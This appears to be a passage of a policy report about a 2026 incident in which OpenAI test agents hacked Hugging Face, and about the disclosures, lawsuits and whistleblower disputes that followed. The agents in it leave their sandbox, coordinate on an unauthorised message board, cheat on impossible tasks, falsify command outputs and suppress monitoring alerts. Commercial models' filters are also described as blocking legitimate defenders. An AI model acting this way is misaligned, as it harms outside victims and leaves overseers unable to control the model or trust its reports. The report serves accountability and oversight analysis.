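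People still have reasons to keep quiet. An engineer who expects blame for a mistake may fix it without telling anyone, and a company that expects lawsuits may hide an incident. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs the company *L* in fines and damages. Hiding it costs *L* plus a penalty *P* for concealment, but only if somebody finds out, which has probability *q*. Disclosure is cheaper on average only if *L* < *q*(*L* + *P*), so *P* must exceed *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The penalty must be greater than the liability if the chance of discovery is one in two, and more than nine times the liability if the chance is one in ten. A near miss has no victim to notice it, so it is especially unlikely to be discovered.

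### The break-in, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
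| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to the hacking test and the message board, and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
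| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in and its report to law enforcement, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff begin to stop the test |
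| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company; they conclude that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face was the first to notice and disclose the break-in. OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in a week after it ended and twelve days after the agents had reached the internet. This was partly luck, because the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network, which the company says was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the link.

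OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and the same outside account appeared in both investigations.

Hugging Face's early notice was useful even though the company did not yet know who the attacker was or whether customers' data was affected. It advised users to replace their access tokens. It also reported that when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models, but this solves the problem only for Hugging Face.

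### Three early warnings

OpenAI had three chances to prevent the break-in. The alert of 27 June is the clearest case of a wrong grade. The staff on call had found agents communicating without permission and moving around a network, and the worst plausible outcome was much like what followed. Letting the test run looked reasonable at the time because they knew of no harm to outsiders.

The response on 5 July was stronger. Staff rebuilt the service within a day and reported a flaw in it to JFrog, which makes the software. But they treated the event as a security fault and did not investigate why agents were cooperating without authorisation. The leaders who handled it did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen one in May. With a shared incident log, the two teams might have connected the events before OpenAI restarted the tests.

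These failures are easier to see in hindsight. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who said that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data from many simultaneous tests. OpenAI seems to have been unsure how much blame to accept. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

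### OpenAI's disclosures from July to August

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack, but wrote that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI did not mention in the post that the break-in had been over for six days by then, or that staff had seen warnings since May.

Reuters reported the delay on 25 July, citing unnamed sources. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. A month later, the company's technical report confirmed the delay. It differed from the Reuters story on at least one detail: OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, about three days before the first contact Reuters described, though only to ask about its own data.

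On 29 July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using message boards for months, and that an outage in early July had led staff to discover that agents had compromised the internal service (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's 37-page technical report came out three weeks later. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's and pointed out that it left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

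Five weeks is not long for an investigation of this size, but OpenAI could have said sooner that its staff had investigated related activity on 27 June and 5 July, because it had handled both as security matters at the time.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI also invited in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

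Many of the agents had test problems that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they had found a way to get the required answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to reject those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer never checked how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

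This changed the root-cause analysis. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. That explanation suggests storing the solutions more securely, which would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. OpenAI now also plans to reward models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping.

The investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether the company's own investigation and fixes were adequate. The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

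Their access improved as they asked for more. OpenAI first gave them about 285 selected transcripts of agents' work. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the attack activity. The AI analysts made errors that the team did not catch for some time. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained command results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the team found were small, easily spotted experiments, but future investigators may not be able to assume that an agent's records are intact.

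OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they marked in the text every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also knew that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI's ability to refuse future investigations still gave it some influence over this one.

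### Corrective actions

OpenAI's two publications of 26 August describe some fixes as complete and others as plans.

| Action | Status on 26 August, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Block the hacking test and shut down the main model involved | Done by 25 July |
| Monitor agents' written reasoning during training and tests | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools |
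| Pause the activity if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In force |
| Move risky work to better isolated systems | Under way; some research was resuming |
| Define which behaviour staff must escalate, who responds and who can stop a run | In development |
| Shut down severe cases automatically | A long-term goal |

The escalation rules address the mistake of 27 June most directly. The planned triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, which staff had seen that day and in May.

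OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after using what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour. A fairer test would use a kind of misconduct that the monitors' designers had not seen.

There is little outside evidence that the fixes are complete. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check them. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but those findings mostly concern what happened in July. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that release standards had become stricter, but the break-in happened during testing, so the decision is weak evidence that the fixes are complete.

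According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The finding casts doubt on a safeguard at the centre of OpenAI's plan, though the company showed candour by publishing it.

### Other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

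In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly. OpenAI later disclosed six further reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

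The press reported more cases in September, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and websites of US government agencies. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors accuse OpenAI of keeping at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. They quote Altman's response to the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch founded AIWI, and the three argue against leaving safety to the companies.

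The article also criticizes OpenAI for disclosing the July break-in only after Hugging Face had. The order is correct, but OpenAI says it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It disclosed their role a day after it found out. Better monitoring would help with the July failure, which was mainly one of detection, but not with the wiki case, which, as Koch describes it, was a failure of disclosure.

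A company can have good reasons to delay a public announcement, for example if it would reveal a flaw that others have not yet fixed. Those reasons seldom justify waiting to tell the victim, who needs to change passwords and check for damage.

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The companies may have searched their records because of OpenAI's disclosure, or they may have already known and found it easier to speak once a competitor had. Anthropic's disclosure of its eleven-month filter gap, also in August, is of a rarer kind because outsiders had little chance of discovering the failed control.

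METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported in July. OpenAI's long public list of incidents is therefore weak evidence that its models behave worse than others. OpenAI has also had more scrutiny than its competitors, and companies that look harder for incidents tend to find more of them.

### California's lawsuit

The break-in fell outside California's incident-reporting law, which covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also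 alleges that the company misled the public by assuring people that it kept such tests under strict control.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests but had made only 27 of these cases public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of the cases. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and the two counts may use different definitions. Still, the larger number became public through a state investigation, in which Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September.

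OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said the company would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

The state wants fines of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, about the value of the computing credits that METR's investigators used. The state could count violations in other ways, and it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than the fines.

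The lawsuit's effect on developers' openness depends on what the court punishes. The complaint cites OpenAI's October report on disabled monitoring and a research report from a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. If such publications help establish liability for the break-in, that raises *L*, the cost of disclosure in the earlier formula, and lawyers at other developers may advise against publishing similar ones. If the court instead punishes OpenAI for misleading the public, it raises *P*, the penalty for concealment, and gives developers a reason to be open.

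### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

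The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it could expose differences between a company's public statements and its internal records. Because it covers more than one developer, it may also show whether OpenAI's record is unusual.

The danger is that staff will write less down, because an honest root-cause analysis contains sentences such as "we saw this in May and did nothing", which help engineers but also opposing lawyers. Companies often have their lawyers hire outside investigators, partly because this can keep some findings confidential in court. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had retained experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its outside counsel. This arrangement is normal after a serious breach, and OpenAI still published a long account, but it gives lawyers more say over what others can learn.

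Regulators could reduce the damage by treating near misses that developers report promptly more leniently than those they conceal. Leniency would be harder to defend for incidents that cause serious harm, since Hugging Face had to rebuild its systems regardless of what OpenAI disclosed afterwards.

### What developers share and what public databases miss

Information sharing between companies works best for software flaws. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw the day after its staff found the compromised service, and security researchers have long had routines for such notices. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in mentions no similar warning to other AI developers that agents were cooperating without permission. Those developers' agents might do the same on different software, where a fix from JFrog would not help.

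The Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement in 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders generally cannot see these exchanges, so they can't tell how often companies share reports of near misses. The break-in also shows the limits of an arrangement among the largest developers, because Hugging Face, the company that most needed a warning, was a supplier and customer of the industry.

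In May, OpenAI's agents had used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face would still have learned from an early notice that AI agents were misusing its users' accounts, but OpenAI does not say when it first knew of the May episode.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database depend mainly on news reports. They are good at recording harm that has a visible victim, and they let anyone compare cases across companies. The break-in would appear in such a database, but the alert of 27 June would not have appeared at the time because nobody outside OpenAI knew about it. The entries also don't usually show how many times agents ran without trouble, so a rising count of incidents could mean more failures, more use of agents or more reporters covering the subject.

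News reports also rarely contain enough evidence to establish a cause. Fortune (2026) reported that after the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release redacted records of what the agents had done. OpenAI published short excerpts and gave METR and Redwood fuller transcripts. Researchers elsewhere cannot check the published conclusions against most of the evidence.

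METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. A shared log without company names could also include near misses, much as aviation's confidential reporting system does. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed entry might identify its source, but other developers could have learned from even a short entry in June that they should look for message boards.

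## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and the proposed federal whistleblower law

Five weeks after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in. All three believe the stated reason was a pretext. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute because OpenAI has not published its evidence. American law offers little protection to employees who warn of dangers that are legal, though Congress has been considering proposals to change that.

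### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni about their dismissal, describes their work, much of which involved people outside the company. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the break-in investigation. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. A petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees popularised the term.

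Most of the dates come from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | The Information reports concerns about whether people can monitor OpenAI's new Astra model |
| 12 September | Sam Altman publicly supports giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees |
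| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the dismissals; OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its trust |
| 7 October | An OpenAI research leader writes to staff: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |
| 8 October | The three publish their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI repeats in public that they violated clear policies |

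### A different reason for each dismissal

The three researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for their dismissal, though the first reports described the dismissals as a single case. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz (2026) cited the Journal's report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

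Korbak says the company told him in a meeting that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. He replies that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation while he was taking part in it.

Balesni says OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, worked with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The dispute is over whether the edited materials were still confidential and whether he had permission to share them.

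In Wang's account, which does not involve evaluators, an executive had given her access to an email inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. If her account is complete, dismissal was a very harsh response.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its public statement refers to a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's denial that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

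| Question | OpenAI | The three researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules on sensitive information? | Yes, clear rules, more than once | No, they followed the company's norms as they then stood |
| Did they give outsiders confidential information? | Reportedly suspects so, but has given no public details | No |
| Did OpenAI dismiss them over safety? | No | Yes |
| Should outside evaluators go on working with OpenAI? | Yes | Yes |

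Nobody outside the dispute knows what information it concerns. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) mentions suspected leaks of model designs. These leaks would carry different risks, since infrastructure details would help an intruder and model designs would help a competitor. The three researchers also deny leaking to The Information, and mention a rumour about a board-level memo that OpenAI never raised with them.

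OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A detailed accusation could reveal the secret the company is trying to protect and further harm the researchers' reputations. But if Korbak's account is right and his colleagues' experience was similar, neither reason explains why OpenAI would not give each of them a written list of violations.

### The Signal chats

Later in October, reports of possible evidence appeared. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outside investigators OpenAI had allowed to examine the break-in.

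Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because careful people also use them for ordinary conversations. Suppose one in ten employees in such a position leaks secrets, and that nine in ten leakers and six in ten non-leakers use disappearing messages. Finding that an employee uses them then raises the probability that the employee is a leaker from 10 to only about 14 per cent.

The disappearing-message setting is more serious if the chats were about company business. An employer has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell outside investigators, and a researcher who lets messages disappear loses the best evidence of innocence. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had a rule about this or which conversations took place on Signal.

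The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest did not involve the dismissed employees, but it may have made OpenAI less willing to give staff the benefit of the doubt.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and nineteen other House Democrats sent Altman a letter with eleven sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested a promise that it would not dismiss people for sharing safety information. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer such a letter.

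In the letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. These warnings may matter more than the Signal chats, but OpenAI did not mention them in its 31 August answer to an earlier letter from Casar. If the account is right, at least two employees correctly reported the problem through ordinary internal channels, and the company still did not fix it in time.

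None of the three dismissed researchers appears to have sued OpenAI or settled with it, though a settlement or a complaint to a labour agency could remain confidential.

### The January dismissal and Jacob Coxon's testimony

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) treats the case as an example of how hard it is to prove retaliation.

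The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Suppose a company dismisses 2 per cent of its staff each year, at random times. The chance that an employee loses their job in the four weeks after making a complaint would then be about 1 in 650. But if 1,000 employees complained each year, one or two of them would lose their jobs within four weeks by coincidence. To tell retaliation from coincidence, an investigator would need to know when the discrimination allegation first arose, who decided on the dismissal, and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of the same thing.

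Jacob Coxon's case is different because he spoke out after leaving. Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, testified to the New York City Council on 5 October. The Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports his warning that the leading companies have no known way to stop their systems from pursuing goals that nobody gave them. NPR writes that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, evidently Coxon, whose warnings caught lawmakers' attention. Some executives of leading AI companies have also called for slower development, so Coxon and the industry may disagree less than the word "whistleblower" suggests.

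### What a retaliation claim must show

The statutes differ, but an employee who claims retaliation generally has to establish four things:

- **A protected subject.** The report was about something the law covers, usually a breach of the law and sometimes a particular kind of danger.
- **A protected recipient.** The employee told someone the law recognises, such as a regulator or, under many statutes, a manager.
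- **A reasonable belief.** The employee honestly believed the report, and someone with the same knowledge and training could have believed it too. The report does not have to be right.
- **A causal link.** The employer punished the employee because of the report.

The engineer at the invented company, who found that a manager had switched off the account monitor, would have little trouble showing reasonable belief, having seen the logs. The claim would survive even if another team had installed a better monitor without the engineer's knowledge. Telling a safety officer or a regulator would often also satisfy the second test.

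The causal link is harder to prove, because the employer controls most of the evidence and can nearly always find another reason for the punishment. Some laws therefore ease the employee's burden of proof. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, the employee need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the employee does not also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. The employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

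The engineer's case is weakest on the subject of the disclosure, because switching off the monitor broke the company's own safety framework but may not have broken any law.

### Warnings about lawful dangers

Most American whistleblower laws exist to help the government enforce other laws, such as those against fraud, pollution or unsafe workplaces. Few rules specify how closely an AI developer must monitor its models during a test, so an employee who reports poor monitoring may have no violation to cite.

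The two OpenAI employees would have been in this position if the company had punished them for their warnings, though nobody has reported that it did. California now argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI's testing was unlawful, but it sued months later and relies on general laws. An engineer could hardly have been expected to foresee that argument. The law gave the employees the least protection before anything had happened, when their warnings were most useful.

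The federal Whistleblower Protection Act already covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees. A federal scientist who tested a model and warned that it could escape would have a stronger claim than an OpenAI researcher who gave the same warning. Sayidali and colleagues describe state law as patchy and say that most states protect only reports of legal violations.

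### The proposals in Congress

The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend the danger standard to private AI companies. Its protections have since been included in an amendment to the annual defense bill, a more promising route because Congress passes that bill every year. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, covers AI much more broadly.

| Proposal | Origin | Whistleblower protections | Status |
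|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, in May 2025 | Covers AI employees who report breaches of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Amendment to the defense bill | Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, in June 2026 | Nearly identical, with contractors covered as well | Proposed; Congress was still weighing provisions of the defense bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun |
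| Great American AI Act | A bipartisan draft | Has its own protections | A draft in August 2026 |

Sayidali and colleagues write that the proposals include a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on contracts that force future disputes into private arbitration. The ban matters because arbitration keeps evidence from the public and from other employees with similar complaints.

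The scope of the protection depends on the words "substantial and specific". Courts have applied them to government employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. The two OpenAI employees' warning would probably meet this standard, because it concerned particular models, a particular gap in monitoring and tests that were about to start or already running. Coxon's testimony, as reported, was about the whole industry and might be too general.

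A good risk register could help an employee here, because an entry that gives a scenario's likelihood, severity and warning indicators contains most of what the court looked for. The engineer could point to the company's own estimate that expected deaths would rise from 1 to 4 a year without the monitor. Companies might respond by writing vaguer registers, which would be a drawback of the law.

Grassley's bill, as introduced, would let a dismissed employee complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court if the department did not decide in time. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses, which may be worth the most to AI staff. Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $400,000 and loses $3 million in unvested shares. If the case takes a year, double back pay would be $800,000, about a quarter of the value of the shares. Reinstatement is also less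 useful in a small team that handles secrets, since colleagues may no longer trust the person who returns.

Sayidali and colleagues support the proposals but argue that they do not yet address all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to borrow more tools from existing federal whistleblower law. Congress and the SEC built up financial regulation in this way, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's collapse, the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 crisis, and later SEC rules against the methods companies used to buy silence. OpenAI's old exit agreements are a good reason to address such methods in AI before a disaster happens.

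### How the researchers' case fits these tests

Korbak, Balesni and Wang both raised concerns inside OpenAI and worked with people outside it. The two activities have different legal weaknesses.

| Test | Concerns raised inside OpenAI | Conversations with outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Protected subject | Uncertain under existing law; models that people can no longer monitor might count as a danger under the federal proposals | The same, if the conversations contained warnings |
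| Protected recipient | Probably met, since managers and directors usually count | Probably not met, since METR and Redwood are private organisations |
| Reasonable belief | Strong, since OpenAI's chief scientist has voiced similar worries about monitoring | Strong for the same reason |
| Causal link | Disputed, with little public evidence | Stronger, since Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI named these conversations as the problem |

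The conversations for which OpenAI allegedly punished the researchers are therefore the ones the law is least likely to protect. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, made this point before the researchers had given their side. Nolan quotes him as saying that existing law generally protects Californian employees who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside AI safety group, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

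Grassley's bill would not clearly change that. It lists as recipients federal authorities, Congress and people inside the company who can act on the report. A lawyer might argue that an evaluator investigating at the company's invitation belongs in the last group. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects reports to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. But METR's findings are more credible because it took no payment and stressed its independence, and those facts also weaken this argument.

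The researchers' own defence creates another difficulty for a whistleblower claim, which needs a particular warning that the employer punished. They say that they shared nothing confidential and acted within their jobs. That is a good answer to an accusation of misconduct, but it does not identify such a warning. Korbak and Balesni might point to what they said about models becoming harder to monitor, but they would have to show when they said it, to whom, and that it influenced the decision.

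Wang would have to show that the email incident was an excuse for dismissing her. Her link with the pacing petition is one possible motive, but hundreds of her colleagues also signed it, so a court would want to know why OpenAI treated her differently. The dismissed employees published the letter of 8 October after they lost their jobs, so it cannot help any of them prove why OpenAI dismissed them.

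None of this settles whether OpenAI acted fairly, because an employer can lawfully dismiss an at-will employee for a bad reason that no statute forbids.

### Secrecy, security and outside evaluators

OpenAI has a stronger case for secrecy than most companies. Competitors, including those abroad, could use its model designs to catch up, and attackers could use a description of its computer systems to steal the models. Outside evaluators also talk to several developers, so a detail that one company shares could accidentally reach another. If the law protected every disclosure to a group that described itself as concerned with AI safety, an employee could pass secrets to almost anyone and claim immunity.

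But evaluators cannot investigate well if they see only what lawyers have approved. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, for example, were a limited selection. A technical contact inside the company can explain what such a selection leaves out and which records to ask for next. If contacts fear being fired for a helpful answer, they will give shorter answers, and the evaluators may never learn what they missed.

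Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for sharing it. They note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that called for independent evaluators. The contrast is uncomfortable for OpenAI, but the criticism assumes that contact with evaluators was the reason for the dismissals, which the company disputes. A company can also give evaluators access without letting each employee decide what to tell them.

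The harm to other staff depends less on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot easily verify this, and the three have an interest in claiming it, but it is plausible. Employees who do not know which conversation led to the dismissals will avoid similar ones, including conversations that OpenAI wants them to have. A fuller explanation would reduce this effect even if the dismissals were justified. If OpenAI cannot publish one, it could let an independent lawyer examine the evidence and report only whether the three broke a rule that existed at the time and whether the company had treated similar breaches the same way.

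A narrower legal protection could also answer much of Bullock's objection. It would cover employees only when they share information relevant to an evaluator's investigation, and only if the developer has already engaged that evaluator and the evaluator has agreed to keep the developer's secrets. Employees would have to use a company channel that keeps a record, and they would need approval to share model designs or security details. The employer could not punish anyone who stayed within these limits, but it could discipline an employee who moved the conversation to disappearing messages. If OpenAI had set such rules in the summer, the record might have shown whether Korbak broke them.

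The company could adopt most of this without waiting for Congress. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. The research leader told staff in a memo of 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

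## What California, New York and Illinois require

Federal whistleblower proposals are still pending in Congress, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and parts of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. California's was the only one in force in July 2026, and it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

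### Duties, deadlines and fines

The table summarises AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
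| Who must comply | Frontier developers, who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | The same, but in more detail | The same as California |
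| Reportable incidents | Four kinds, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic damage | The same four | The same four |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
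| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who work on severe risks; large developers need an anonymous channel | No section on whistleblowers | Similar to California |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |

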